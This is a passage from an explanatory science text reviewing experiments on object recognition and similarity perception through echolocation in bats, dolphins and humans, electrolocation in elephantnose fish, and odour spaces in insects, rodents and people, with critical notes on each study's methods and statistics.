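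Once the bats scored above 80 per cent, the researchers mixed in trials with the same objects at 0.67, 0.8, 1.25 and 1.5 times their original size. They rewarded the bat on these trials whichever arm it chose, so it could not learn the right answer from the food. One bat matched all eight altered objects to their originals significantly more often than chance, another matched six and the third matched three. A computer program that compared the echoes as the bat's inner ear would register them could not do this reliably.

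Two sounds, like two colours, can differ greatly at the receptors yet lie close together in the similarity space. The bats probably noticed that the altered echoes differed from the originals, but they treated them as the same object. Dagmar von Helversen had earlier found that a nectar-feeding bat, *Glossophaga soricina*, could recognise real shapes of different sizes, and proposed that it did so by following how the echo's spectrum changed with angle. The phantoms' echoes were the same from every angle, so such changes can help but are not essential.

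Firzlaff and colleagues then looked for a basis for this ability in the auditory cortex of four other, lightly anaesthetised bats. They played 25 versions of each object's echo, combining five depths with five surface areas. Only the versions in which depth and area grew together matched real changes in size. Of 109 recording sites, each with one to three neurons, 14 responded best to these correctly scaled versions of at least one object. At 62 sites, the response depended only on surface area, and so on loudness.

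The neural evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. The researchers found 15 size-invariant response patterns at 14 sites, and only one site responded this way to both objects. They examined seven of the 14 sites more closely, and only two of these also distinguished the two objects, which a bat would need for recognition. Their criterion allowed a 5 per cent chance of a false positive for each of the 218 patterns tested, so roughly ten of the 15 could have arisen by chance. Changing the overall loudness by 10 decibels also changed how they classified 18 of 21 sites, although an awake bat might adjust for this, since it knows how loudly it called. The researchers think the responses are hard-wired because these bats had never heard the phantoms, but the bats had presumably heard echoes from real objects of many sizes.

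### The back of a dome

Sound bends around obstacles and enters openings more readily than light does, so an echo can reveal parts of an object that are hidden from view. Teshima and colleagues tested this with Japanese house bats, *Pipistrellus abramus*, and five 3D-printed domes. They modelled one dome, the original, on the paper domes in which the bats roosted, giving it a rough surface and holes at the front and back. Of the other four, one had no back half, one had a plugged rear hole, one a plugged front hole and one a smooth surface. All but the dome with the plugged front hole looked much like the original from the front.

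The researchers trained five bats to walk to the original dome for mealworms, under long-wavelength light that the bats could hardly see. They then tested the bats without a reward, presenting the original beside each altered dome 15 times per bat. Three bats took all four tests, and the other two took only the test with the smooth dome.

| Altered dome | Bats tested | Average choice of the original |
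|---|---|---|
| Back half missing | 3 | 100% |
| Front hole plugged | 3 | 100% |
| Rear hole plugged | 3 | 55.7% |
| Smooth surface | 5 | 68% |

Simulated echoes explain much of this pattern. The original dome returned one echo from its front surface after about 1.2 milliseconds and another after about 2.2, from sound that entered the front hole and reflected off the inside of the rear wall. Removing the back or plugging the front hole greatly weakened the second echo. Plugging the rear hole barely changed it, because most of the rear wall was already there. Differences in the second echo predicted the bats' success better than differences in the first, though this comparison rests on only four altered domes.

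The average for the smooth dome combines very different individual results. One bat chose the original in 93 per cent of trials and another in 80 per cent, while two others were at chance. The first echo had a notch near 60 kilohertz for every dome except the smooth one, and Teshima and colleagues suggest that the two successful bats used this notch. Bats of the same species may therefore weigh the same cues differently, as individual bees may after different training.

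As in other generalization tests, a score near 50 per cent could mean that the bats noticed the plugged rear hole but ignored it. The simulation makes it more likely that they could not detect it, because the two echoes were so alike.

### Plants

Foliage returns a much more complicated echo than a dome because each leaf reflects part of the call and the reflections overlap. In *Plant Classification from Bat-Like Echolocation Signals*, Yovel, Franz and colleagues (2008) tested whether such echoes still identify the plant. They sent bat-like calls at apple trees, spruces, blackthorns, beeches and a field of corn, and trained a simple program to tell each from the other four by a single echo.

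The researchers measured success as the probability that the program ranked a random echo from the chosen plant above a random echo from the other plants. Guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.97 for spruce, 0.95 for corn, 0.91 for blackthorn, 0.88 for apple and 0.81 for beech. It could also classify echoes from angles that were not in its training data.

Spruce was easiest to recognise because its needles are small compared with many of the wavelengths in the call and scatter them diffusely, while broad leaves produce strong separate reflections. For spruce, the program compared high and low frequencies early in the echo and overall strength later. For corn, it relied mainly on timing, because the rows of the field returned separate bursts of sound with gaps between them. The echo of an apple tree still sometimes resembled that of a corn field, although the two look very different.

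The program shows that echoes carry enough information to separate the plant groups, but not that bats use it. The researchers also cite evidence that Natterer's bats learn to tell conifers from broad-leaved trees, a distinction people make by sight. This gives some support to the shared-kinds view. However, the researchers gave the program the groupings, so its success does not show that an animal would form those groups unprompted.

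### From echo to sight in dolphins

Adam Pack and Louis Herman at the University of Hawaii tested a dolphin for cross-modal transfer, the ability to recognise through one sense an object learned through another. They placed a shape underwater in a box with an opaque plastic front, which lets sound through but blocks the view. The dolphin examined the shape by echolocation and then had to recognise it by sight, either in air or on a television screen. In other trials it saw the shape first and then had to recognise it by echo. The researchers used 16 shapes in eight pairs. Researchers have also tested electric fish for cross-modal transfer.

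The dolphin recognised the shapes immediately in both directions. Discover's *Seeing With Sonar* (1996) identifies her as Elele, an eight-year-old female bottlenose dolphin. Her immediate success matters because a dolphin could also learn, over many trials, that a certain echo goes with a certain appearance. In that case she would start at chance, because the association would be arbitrary, like that between a word and an object.

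It is less clear what dolphins transfer between echolocation and sight. Herman said that dolphins can "see" through sound, and Pack that they identify complex objects "holistically", as Altonn (2002) reported in *Dolphins' sonar found to rival eyesight*. Heidi Harley and colleagues disagreed in *Dolphin Echolocation Is Not Seeing with Sound*, a 2013 article for the Acoustical Society of America. They accept that dolphins combine echoes and sight to perceive a single object, but compare this to how people combine the shape, colour, jangle and texture of keys. Someone who has felt a key in a pocket can recognise it on a table, but that does not mean they saw it with their fingers. A study of dolphin brains, described in an article on Magzter, also suggests that exploring by touch may be the closest people can come to imagining echolocation.

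Dolphins may be able to relate what they learn through echolocation and vision about people's movements, not just about still objects. Kuczaj, Solangi and colleagues present evidence for this in *Recognition and Discrimination of Human Actions Across the Senses of Echolocation and Vision*.

### One dolphin and four materials

Pack and Herman filled their pipes with dry sand and did not record the echoes, so Wei and colleagues studied how the material affects recognition. Ginsan, a male Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin at Ocean Park Hong Kong, examined an object by echo in a covered underwater box, then swam across the pool and chose its match by sight in air. The researchers built four shapes in four materials, and the objects on display were always made of the same material as the hidden one. They designed the shapes in pairs that reflected similar amounts of sound, so that he could not choose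 correctly from loudness alone.

| Material | Correct choices | Alternatives | Trials | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-filled pipes | 92.7% | 4 | 96 | 25% |
| Thin air-filled pipes wrapped in foam | 88.5% | 4 | 96 | 25% |
| Water-filled pipes | 62.5% | 2 | 48 | 50% |
| Rows of foam balls | 58.3% | 2 | 48 | 50% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that Ginsan could not match the water-filled pipes or the foam balls. They report p = 0.026 for the water-filled pipes, which would normally count as a success, but this is the probability of getting exactly 30 of 48 trials right by guessing. The usual test uses the probability of getting 30 or more right, which is about 0.056. The result is therefore borderline, and 48 trials are too few to show whether Ginsan had lost the ability or only become much worse at matching.

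In the simulation, most of the click passed through the water-filled pipe, and the foam balls scattered it in many directions, which may explain why these materials were difficult. The two kinds of object that Ginsan matched well returned strong, simple echoes. But Wei and colleagues simulated a flat slice through a single cylinder rather than the real shapes, and left out echoes from the pool and the box.

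The number of alternatives also differed between materials, though the researchers say that Ginsan did poorly with water and foam balls even in early trials with four alternatives. They tested the materials in separate periods, and his accuracy varied over time. *A dolphin-inspired compact sonar for underwater acoustic imaging* (Vishnu, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues, 2022) reports that in September 2014 he chose correctly in only 13 of 20 trials with air-filled objects and four to choose from. This was still far above chance, and he was correct in all six trials with two of the shapes, a square and a double F.

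Vishnu and colleagues guarded against cues other than the echo. A curtain of bubbles blocked Ginsan's clicks until he was in position, and blinds covered the display until he had finished. The person at the hidden box did not know where the alternatives were, and the person at the display did not know which object was in the box.

They also recorded the echoes with 16 underwater microphones to test whether the sound contained information about the objects' shapes. A standard method of reconstructing images from the recordings gave blurred results in which the square and the double F looked almost the same. A second method assumed that the object filled only a small part of the box and that a real reflection would show up at many frequencies. It produced images with recognisable parts of the correct shape.

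The echoes therefore contained enough information about shape for Ginsan to form a spatial representation, but the images do not show that he formed one. The researchers chose recordings from trials he got right, and the assumption of a mostly empty box suits thin pipes well. Their array was about twice as wide as a dolphin's head.

Dolphins seem to pick up fine detail by echo despite having a small receiver. Sound at 120 kilohertz has a wavelength of about 1.25 centimetres in water. Dividing that by the width of a 20-centimetre head gives an angular resolution of 0.0625 radians, or 3.6 degrees, for a simple sonar that uses one frequency. Vishnu and colleagues cite experiments in which dolphins achieved 1 degree. Dolphins may do better because their clicks contain many frequencies and they can steer the beam. Moving around the object could also help. Hoffmann-Kuhnt, Chitre and colleagues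 studied this in *Is Synthetic Aperture an Essential Tool for Echoic Shape Recognition in Dolphins?* and, according to Vishnu and colleagues, found that movement was not essential.

Ginsan and Elele are only two dolphins, so conclusions about dolphins in general should be cautious. Bauer, Cook and Harley (2020), in *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*, note that laboratory studies of marine mammals often have only one or two subjects. In Hong Kong, a second dolphin, Angelo, also matched air-filled objects accurately, but the researchers tested only Ginsan with the other materials.

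### People who click

Some blind people click their tongues and use the echoes to find their way. In *Object recognition via echoes*, Teng, Danforth and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can recognise by touch an object they have examined only by echo. The participants, all blindfolded, were five blind people with at least 10,000 hours of practice and 13 sighted beginners. Each participant clicked at an object on a table, usually for 30 to 90 seconds. The researchers then placed it next to another object, and the participant felt both and said which one they had clicked at.

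Sixteen of the objects were everyday things such as a mug and a roll of tape. The other 16 were unfamiliar shapes built from toy bricks, all with the same weight, material and volume. The blind group was right in 61.7 per cent of trials with everyday objects and 56.7 per cent with the brick shapes, both reliably above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The sighted group scored 57.0 per cent with everyday objects, also reliably above chance, but its 54.4 per cent with the brick shapes was not.

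The brick shapes test shape perception better than everyday objects, which also differ in material. Someone who heard only that an object was soft could rule out a mug by touch without knowing the shape of either object. With the brick shapes, the blind group scored less than 7 percentage points above chance, and only one of its five members was reliably above chance individually. The blind and sighted groups did not differ significantly, though with so few experts the study could easily have missed a difference.

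Teng and colleagues put this performance in visual terms by briefly showing 22 sighted people blurred pictures of the brick shapes, then asking them to find the same shape by touch. Their scores roughly matched those of the echolocators when the blur had a standard deviation of about 2.5 degrees, five times the apparent width of the full moon. People therefore seem able to transfer shape information from echo to touch, but only coarsely. Teng and colleagues also cite work showing that bats integrate echo and visual representations of objects they have learned.

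### A common representation or a few shared features

Cross-modal transfer has two main explanations. The animal may build a common representation of the object, including how its parts are arranged, that both senses can access. Or it may extract a few features that both senses provide, such as whether the object is tall or wide, and compare only those. Both explanations predict immediate success with new objects, so such success does not show which is correct.

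A dolphin could score well by noticing only a few features. Suppose it notices only whether a shape is tall or wide and whether it is open or closed. These two features could sort 16 shapes into four classes of four. If the researcher pairs the shapes at random, the chance that both belong to the same class is 3/15, or 20 per cent. The dolphin then guesses in 20 per cent of trials and is right in the rest, so it scores 90 per cent. With four alternatives, the expected score falls to about 73 per cent. Ginsan scored much higher than that with air-filled pipes, but he had only four shapes to tell apart, and two yes-or-no features are enough to do that.

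The failures with water and foam balls do not settle the question either. A weak or scattered echo may contain too little information to build a common representation, much as a photograph can be too blurred to recognise. Or it may lack the one or two features Ginsan relied on. After years of training with air-filled shapes, he may also have learned to associate each shape's echo with its appearance. This would explain his success with the foam-wrapped pipes, whose echoes were similar, but not Elele's immediate success with new shapes.

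Some evidence counts against a detailed common representation. *Recognition of aspect-dependent geometric solids by an echolocating Atlantic bottlenosed dolphin*, a University of Hawaii study of objects whose echoes change with orientation, cites earlier findings that dolphins cannot automatically infer an object's structure. A dolphin should recognise an object from a new angle if it represents the object's parts in space, but might not if it remembers particular echoes. The people in Teng's study also transferred only a little information about shape, although they could form detailed representations of the same objects by touch.

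The dolphin results are probably best explained by a representation of overall shape that is richer than one or two features but poorer than a visual image. The evidence that it is richer is stronger than the evidence that it is poorer, since nobody has measured how much detail a dolphin carries between vision and echolocation. Even a detailed representation common to both senses would show only that they agree within one brain after a lifetime of meeting the same objects through both, not that species with different senses group objects in the same way.

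Recording which shapes a dolphin confuses would test the explanations more directly than measuring its success rate. Researchers could present every pair from a large set of shapes and make one table of confusions for sight alone, one for echo alone, and one for matching across the two senses. If the dolphin carried over only height and openness, nearly all its errors across the senses would be between shapes that share both features, however different their other parts. If it had a common representation, shapes with similar layouts should be the hardest to separate across the senses, and changing one small part should make an object slightly easier to distinguish. Dolphins' visual similarity judgements provide the first table, but the cross-modal experiments described here used too few shapes to fill in the other two.

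## Electric fish and the recognition of objects by electric field

The elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, lives in muddy rivers and lakes in Central and West Africa and searches the bottom for insect larvae at night. Like an echolocating bat, it examines objects with a signal it produces itself. It generates a weak electric field and senses how nearby objects change this field at its skin. This ability, called active electrolocation, works only within about a body length of the fish.

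### From pulse to electric image

*Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory-motor integration* (Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera, 2023) describes how the electric sense works. Neurons in the hindbrain trigger the electric organ, a set of modified muscle cells just in front of the tail fin. The organ produces a pulse that lasts about 0.4 milliseconds and has a positive and a negative phase. The fish sends these pulses slowly and irregularly as it swims, and at up to 80 a second when it inspects an object. Each pulse creates an electric field in the surrounding water, and some of the current passes through the fish's skin.

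An object changes the field if it conducts electricity better or worse than water does. Current concentrates in metal and flows around stone, so the skin facing a piece of metal receives a stronger pulse and the skin facing a stone receives a weaker one. The area of skin where an object has altered the pulse is called its electric image. Receptors in the skin measure these differences. They are densest on the head and on the long, movable chin, sparse on the sides and absent from the tail. The fish also distorts the field when it bends its body, but its brain filters out this effect using a copy of the command to the electric organ.

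Caputi, Aguilera and Pereira (2011), in *Active Electric Imaging*, compared the electric images of a copper cube and a plastic cube, both 20 millimetres wide, placed beside a South American electric fish, *Gymnotus omarorum*. The copper cube strengthened the fish's electric pulse at the centre of its image and weakened it in the surrounding skin. The plastic cube did the reverse and produced a smaller image. If both cubes were painted grey, a person could not tell them apart by eye, but in the fish's receptor space they lie on opposite sides of plain water, which leaves the pulse unchanged. Conversely, a red block that conducts exactly as well as the water is easy to see but has no electric image.

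### Distance

The fish has no lens to focus the field, so an object's image becomes more blurred as the object moves away. The fish can use this blur to judge distance by dividing the steepest slope of the image by its peak. Suppose an object changes the pulse by 10 units at the peak, with a steepest slope of 4 units per centimetre. A larger object at the same distance produces a peak of 20 and a slope of 8, so the ratio is 0.4 for both. If the larger object moves away until the peak is 10 and the slope is 2, the ratio falls to 0.2. The ratio therefore indicates distance regardless of size, which the strength of the image alone cannot do.

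Spheres give a lower ratio than other objects at the same distance, and elephantnose fish often overestimate the distance to a sphere. The fish stopped making these errors as training continued (Schwarz and von der Emde, 2001, *Distance discrimination during active electrolocation in the weakly electric fish Gnathonemus petersii*), so perceived distance depends partly on experience.

The ratio may not work everywhere on the body. When Caputi and colleagues moved a sphere away from the flank of *Gymnotus*, its image widened as expected, but in front of the head the image only weakened and kept its shape. The same may not be true of the elephantnose fish, whose head has a different shape. Skeels and colleagues report that this species can also estimate distance from how the image changes as it moves, a cue that a single receptor could supply.

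### Material and "electric colour"

An object's resistance changes only the strength of the fish's electric pulse, while its capacitance, the ability to store charge briefly, also changes the waveform. In the fish's habitat, almost only living things, such as plants, other fish and insect larvae, have capacitance, so a distorted waveform is usually a sign of a living thing.

von der Emde and Ronacher (1994), in *Perception of electric properties of objects in electrolocating weakly electric fish*, measured how similar objects seem to the fish when they differ only in these properties. They built plastic objects with carbon ends and wired them to resistors and capacitors outside the water, so that they could change an object's electrical properties without changing its shape. To describe the waveform, they divided the height of the positive phase by that of the negative phase. This phase ratio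 was about 0.52 with no object or a purely resistive one, and fell to 0.39 with the most effective capacitor.

Three fish learned to choose an object with a phase ratio of 0.42 over one with a ratio of 0.52. Both objects gave pulses of about 190 millivolts, so strength could not have helped the fish tell them apart. The researchers then offered pairs of new objects without food. The fish preferred whichever object was closer to the rewarded one, in waveform or in strength, and the preference grew with the difference. The effect of strength on these later choices suggests that the fish had noticed it during training.

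The fish chose equally often between an object with the rewarded strength but a phase ratio of 0.50 and one with the rewarded ratio but a strength of 229 millivolts, so the two were equally far from the rewarded object in the fish's similarity space. The city-block metric fitted the choices better than straight-line distance, as it had for honeybee colours. On the city-block metric, an object that differed in both ways would seem twice as different from the rewarded one as either of those two objects, compared with 1.4 times with straight-line distance.

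A fish looking for food cannot rely on these raw distances, because both effects weaken as an object moves away. For example, a larva might change the pulse's strength by 10 per cent and its waveform by 20 per cent when close, but by 5 and 10 per cent when further off. Another nearby object might change both by 10 per cent. Adding the differences in strength and waveform, with equal weight, puts the near larva 15 points from the far larva but only 10 from the other object. Dividing the waveform change by the strength change gives 2 for the larva at both distances and 1 for the other object, so this ratio distinguishes them.

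Gottwald, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish*, call this ratio electric colour. The nervous system has to compute it in a similar way to visual colour. One type of receptor cell responds to the pulse's strength and another to both strength and waveform, so the brain must subtract one signal from the other, as in an opponent channel.

The researchers recorded the pulse near a fish's chin beside animals and plants of various sizes. When they plotted the change in the pulse's waveform against the change in its strength, the points fell along five lines, one each for fish, electric fish, water plants, midge larvae and other insect larvae. Moving an object away shifted its point along the same line. Midge larvae, the species' main food, therefore differ electrically from all the other prey measured.

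The researchers then buried single items in sand, 1 or 5 millimetres deep. Three fish ate every midge larva they found and almost no plant stems or metal rods. They ate the few plant stems under conditions in which the stems' recorded values lay near the midge line. To rule out smell, the researchers offered five fish small electronic components. The fish took 60 to 75 per cent of the capacitors with the electric colour of midge larvae. They took only 25 to 38 per cent of the resistors that matched other insect larvae because of a weak capacitance in their casing. They rejected all the carbon and plastic particles, which have no electric colour.

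Electric colour seems to be the main cue, but the fish took 93 to 100 per cent of real midge larvae, so smell or the weak fields that larvae produce probably contribute. In a statement from the University of Bonn (2018), Gerhard von der Emde speculated that the preference might be innate, but the fish came from the wild and could have learned it.

This evidence gives some support to the shared-kinds view, because a sense that people lack distinguishes fish, plants and insect larvae much as people do. However, the recordings show only which distinctions the fish could make. The feeding tests show that it does distinguish midge larvae from other things, but this helps it find food, so the result also fits the local-tuning view.

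### Shape and movement

A single pulse can indicate an object's material and distance, but apparently not its shape. A cube's electric image is not cube-shaped, because the field is uneven and the skin is curved. The image has a steeper slope on the flat flank than on the rounded head. Elephantnose fish nevertheless learn to tell shapes apart. Von der Emde, Behr and colleagues (2010, *3-Dimensional Scene Perception during Active Electrolocation in a Weakly Electric Pulse Fish*) tested whether the fish recognise objects regardless of position. Later work cites this study as evidence that they recognise a shape even after it has been rotated.

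One explanation is that the fish use the changes in the image as they move around an object. Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023), in *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*, tested this by restricting the fish's movements. Six fish learned to choose an aluminium sausage over an aluminium sphere or cube of similar volume. They approached each object through a channel between two barriers whose mesh windows let current through. Once the fish had learned the task, the researchers narrowed the channels in some trials, which were unrewarded.

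| Width of channel | Correct choices | Average time to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9 cm | 94% | 6.9 s |
| 12.7 cm | 91% | 6.7 s |
| 9.5 cm | 82% | 9.3 s |
| 6.3 cm | 71% | 26.2 s |

The fish did worse and took longer when they had less room, which supports the idea that movement helps them perceive shape but does not show that they need to move. Even in the narrowest channel their accuracy was well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, although they could still make some back-and-forth movements there. They were 13 to 16 centimetres long, so a channel 6.3 centimetres wide may also have hindered them in ways unrelated to sensing.

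The researchers left the lights on, arguing that the fish's eyes, which resolve only about 3 degrees, are too coarse for this task. But at 2 centimetres, 3 degrees is about 1 millimetre, which is fine enough to tell a sausage from a cube. The fish could therefore have used vision for some of their correct choices in the narrow channel, though this would not explain the decline, since both objects remained visible. A better reason to doubt that the fish used vision is that they tend to ignore it at close range.

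### Recognition across the senses

Schumacher, Burt de Perera and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal object recognition and dynamic weighting of sensory inputs in a fish*, trained elephantnose fish to distinguish two objects with only one sense, then tested them with the other. Fish that had learned the objects by sight recognised them electrically without further training, and vice versa. Researchers had previously found this spontaneous cross-modal transfer only in mammals, including dolphins. In fish trained electrically, the electric sense dominated at close range, but less so as distance from the objects increased.

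Training with one sense might have caused that dominance. Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017) therefore trained five fish with both senses available (*Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*). The fish learned to choose an aluminium sphere over a cross or a block, each 1 centimetre behind a gate. In darkness, all five still chose correctly in more than 93 per cent of trials. The researchers then replaced the aluminium objects with red ones made of agarose, a jelly whose conductivity they had matched to the water's. The fish could see these objects but not sense them electrically. Three fish performed at chance, and the other two chose correctly in 74 and 68 per cent of trials.

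To test whether the three fish had failed because they had never learned what the objects looked like, the researchers cut the spinal cord in front of the electric organ in two of them, which stopped their pulses. These two then chose correctly by sight in 80 and 82 per cent of trials, so they had already known the objects' appearance but could not use it while their electric sense detected only water. When the researchers put clear plastic screens in front of the jelly objects, all five intact fish failed, but the two without pulses succeeded.

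Training can change the dominance of the electric sense. Another five intact fish, trained only with the jelly objects, needed an average of 31.5 days to learn the task, compared with 12.5 days for fish trained with both senses. Three fish that the researchers had silenced before training needed only 6 days. The intact fish probably took longer because they had to learn to disregard their electric sense. Once they had, the plastic screens no longer disturbed them. Similarity judgements in this species therefore depend on the distance to the object and on how reliable the fish has learned each sense to be.

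As with dolphins, it is uncertain how much information about shape these fish transfer between senses. In further tests from the 2017 study, fish using the electric sense seemed to recognise the unrewarded object by particular features, while fish using vision accepted anything with roughly the right outer dimensions. The senses may therefore share little more than an object's overall size and proportions. That could be enough for fish to transfer what they learned in a test with two objects, because a sphere 3 centimetres across and a cross 4 centimetres wide differ in their outer dimensions.

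Zeymer, von der Emde and Wullimann (2018), in *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface*, identified a possible route for this exchange. Using a dye that spreads along nerve fibres, they found orderly connections between the midbrain's visual map and its electric map. These connections could bring together signals from the same place in the fish's surroundings. The study traced only anatomy, so it does not show that fish use this route to recognise objects.

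### Two origins of the electric sense

Active electrolocation evolved independently in Africa and South America about 100 million years ago. Pedraja, Aguilera and colleagues (2014), in *Electric Imaging through Evolution, a Modeling Study of Commonalities and Differences*, simulated the electric fields of the elephantnose fish and four American species. In both groups, the electroreceptors match the fish's own signal, and an object's electric image has a centre and a surround of opposite sign. Receptors are concentrated around the mouth, which suits that area to examining detail, while the rest of the skin is better suited to detecting nearby objects.

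The elephantnose fish, an African species, has a compact electric organ near its tail that discharges all at once. In the American species the organ extends along the body, and in those that produce pulses, its parts discharge in sequence from head to tail, so different areas of skin receive different waveforms from the same discharge. Other American species produce a continuous wave, at up to 1,800 cycles a second, and shift its frequency when a neighbour's is too similar. In the simulations, the elephantnose fish had the strongest field and could detect objects from much further away than any of the American species. But it was the only African species in the comparison, so this difference may not hold for the two groups as a whole.

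The two lineages evolved similar images partly because the same physics applies to both. Any fish that senses its own field in fresh water will receive opposite images from copper and plastic. The similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the two lineages group objects into the same kinds, because it is a similarity in the signals they receive rather than in how they use them. According to Caputi and colleagues, *Gymnotus* can also detect the small waveform changes that capacitive objects cause at its head, so it may be able to perceive electric colour. Researchers could test whether it groups objects as the elephantnose fish does by offering it the same capacitors and resistors.

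## Smell: odour similarity in insects, mice and humans, and machine-learned odour maps

Insects and vertebrates smell with unrelated families of receptor proteins, so any resemblance between their odour similarity spaces cannot come from receptors inherited from a common ancestor. Such a resemblance is hard to test for because nobody has settled what the axes of an odour space should be. Light varies along one physical axis, wavelength, and most animals sample it with a few receptor types. Smell uses many more, with about 350 types in people, 1,200 in rodents and 60 in flies (Giaffar, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2024, *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space*).

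A receptor cell in the nose or antenna usually carries a single receptor type. Cells of the same type signal to the same few glomeruli, small knots of nerve endings in the brain's first smell centre (the olfactory bulb in vertebrates, the antennal lobe in insects). Activity across the glomeruli therefore gives a nearly direct reading of an odour's position in receptor space, which could have hundreds of dimensions.

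Chemistry does not provide a simple ordering of odours either. Molecules differ in size, shape and functional groups, the clusters of atoms that make one molecule an alcohol and another an aldehyde. *Hierarchies of smell* describes cases where adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) leaves a smell unchanged and others where it removes the smell. Molecules with unrelated structures may also smell almost the same.

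### How many dimensions smell has

Researchers know that human colour vision has three dimensions, counting brightness, because people can match any colour by mixing three primary lights but not by mixing two. Meister (2015) notes in *On the dimensionality of odor space* that nobody had done the equivalent experiment for smell. He was responding to a 2014 claim by Bushdid and colleagues that people can distinguish at least a trillion odours.

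Bushdid and colleagues mixed 10, 20 or 30 of 128 odorous substances in equal parts. For each of 260 pairs of mixtures, 26 people sniffed three vials, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. They could tell about half of the pairs apart, and the more ingredients two mixtures shared, the harder they were to distinguish. The researchers worked out how many ingredients must differ before people can distinguish half of the pairs. They then calculated that the 128 substances could make over a trillion mixtures in which every two differ by at least that many ingredients.

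Meister tested the calculation on an imaginary microbe that responds to any mixture in one of three ways. Each ingredient counts as +1 if it attracts the microbe and −1 if it repels it. A mixture with a total above 2 attracts the microbe, one with a total below −2 repels it, and any other total leaves it indifferent. When two mixtures of 30 ingredients differ in 15 of them, the microbe responds to them differently about half the time. From this result, the formula gives about 900 billion discriminable odours, although the microbe can distinguish only three. The formula is wrong because it treats mixtures that often smell different as if every one smelled different from every other, whereas at least two of any four mixtures must produce the same response in the microbe.

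The formula also fails for colour. When Meister applied it to simulated human vision, using mixtures of 30 lights drawn from 128, he obtained more than 10²⁷ colours, whereas experimental estimates are one or two million. He then simulated people who perceive every odour as a point on a circle, with some random error. This simulation fitted the published smell data well, although the simulated people could distinguish only ten odours. The data are therefore compatible with any number from ten to a trillion, so they are not evidence for a trillion. People obviously distinguish more than ten odours, but Meister does not offer a better estimate.

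The number of odours that can be told apart depends heavily on how many dimensions odour perception has. If each dimension allowed ten distinguishable steps, three dimensions would give a thousand odours and twelve would give a trillion. Most estimates of the number of dimensions come from human descriptions of odours. In profiling, a trained panel decides which words on a fixed list apply to an odour, and the share of panellists who choose each word becomes one of the odour's coordinates. Giaffar and colleagues report that a curved surface with fewer than ten dimensions accounts for more than 80 per cent of the variance in such data. Mascart, Tran and colleagues (2026) estimate about six dimensions in *Grounding olfactory perception in language*. One prominent dimension is pleasantness.

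These estimates are biased, because a panel cannot record a difference if its list has no word for it. But there is also evidence from perception itself. Giaffar and colleagues cite work in which a model that describes each molecule with about 20 numbers successfully predicted metamers for human smell.

Hundreds of receptor types can produce a space with few dimensions if they all respond to the same few properties of molecules. Giaffar and colleagues write the affinity of receptor *r* for odorant *o*, meaning how readily the two bind, as

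K_ro = R_r1 Q_1o + R_r2 Q_2o + … + R_rD Q_Do

where each Q is the amount of one property in the molecule, each R is the receptor's sensitivity to that property, and D is the number of properties. Suppose there are just two properties. One receptor is sensitive only to the first, another only to the second, and a third equally to both. The affinity of the third receptor is then always the sum of the other two, so it adds no dimension, just as a third difference between cone signals follows from the other two. Extra receptors could still help an animal detect fainter odours. Giaffar and colleagues assume that D is small and explore what follows, so their model explains how low dimensionality could arise but is not evidence for it.

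### Bees, ants and rats

Fernando Guerrieri and colleagues measured odour similarity in honeybees by training bees on one odour and testing their responses to fifteen others. The sixteen odours covered every combination of four chain lengths (six to nine carbon atoms) and four chemical types (primary alcohols, secondary alcohols, aldehydes and ketones). According to Chittka and Brockmann, a map with three dimensions explains much of the bees' behaviour, although the honeybee's antennal lobe has 160 glomeruli. The most important dimension separates odours by chain length, and the other two separate them by chemical type.

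The three axes partly reflect the choice of odours. The molecules differed only in chain length and type, so the test could not reveal axes for other features, such as ring shapes or sulphur, and three is better understood as a minimum for bees. Like any map, this one leaves out the asymmetries in the bees' choices. Mixtures are also hard to place on it. A mixture of two lights lies between them in colour space, but bees both recognise the ingredients of an odour mixture and treat the mixture as a distinct odour.

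Dupuy, Josens and colleagues (2010), in *Calcium imaging in the ant Camponotus fellah reveals a conserved odour-similarity space*, asked whether an ant's brain arranges odours as a bee's does. They dyed the neurons that carry signals out of the antennal lobe. The dye's fluorescence changes with calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. They then blew eleven of the same kinds of odour over the antennae and measured the dissimilarity of each pair as the distance between the two patterns of activity. They compared these distances with ones they calculated from published recordings of honeybees and rats.

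| Comparison | Odours | Pairs of odours | Correlation of distances | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and honeybee, all odours | 11 | 55 | 0.43 | 0.036 |
| Ant and honeybee, odours tested in every ant | 6 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.018 |
| Ant and rat | 9 | 36 | 0.75 | < 0.001 |

The p-values come from shuffling the distances in one table thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled distances gave a correlation as high as the real one. In all three species the aldehydes fell into the same cluster. The ancestors of insects and mammals separated at least 550 million years ago, and those of ants and bees about 150 million years ago.

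The ant evidence is limited. Only seven of 79 ants gave good signals, mostly from one part of the lobe, and the distances come from five ants. The rats breathed each odour for 45 minutes, while the ants were exposed for one second and the bees for two. The ant distances correlated with the rat distances at least as strongly as with those of the bees, which are much more closely related to ants. The strength of these correlations may therefore depend more on the methods and the odours than on ancestry.

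Dupuy and colleagues attribute the resemblance to how smell receptors work. If an animal has many receptors that each respond to a range of similar molecules, then similar molecules will excite similar sets of receptors, whichever receptors the animal has. Hexanal and heptanal are both aldehydes and differ by one carbon atom, so almost any such system would place them close together. This is a good explanation, but it limits how far the result supports the shared-kinds view. The result shows that the three brains follow chemical resemblance, but not that they sort the odours of food, danger and mates into the same groups. Molecules that differ greatly in structure but usually occur together in nature would be a stronger test.

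### Mice and people

Mandairon, Poncelet and colleagues (2009), in *Humans and Mice Express Similar Olfactory Preferences*, compared which odours mice and people like. Each mouse could put its nose into a hole where a scented swab lay under bedding, and a sensor recorded how long it sniffed there in two minutes. People rated the same odours for pleasantness from 1 to 9. One experiment used nine odours, ten mice and ten people, and the other used ten new odours, twenty mice and twenty people. In both, mice spent longer sniffing the odours that people found more pleasant. How strong or familiar people found an odour did not predict how long mice sniffed it.

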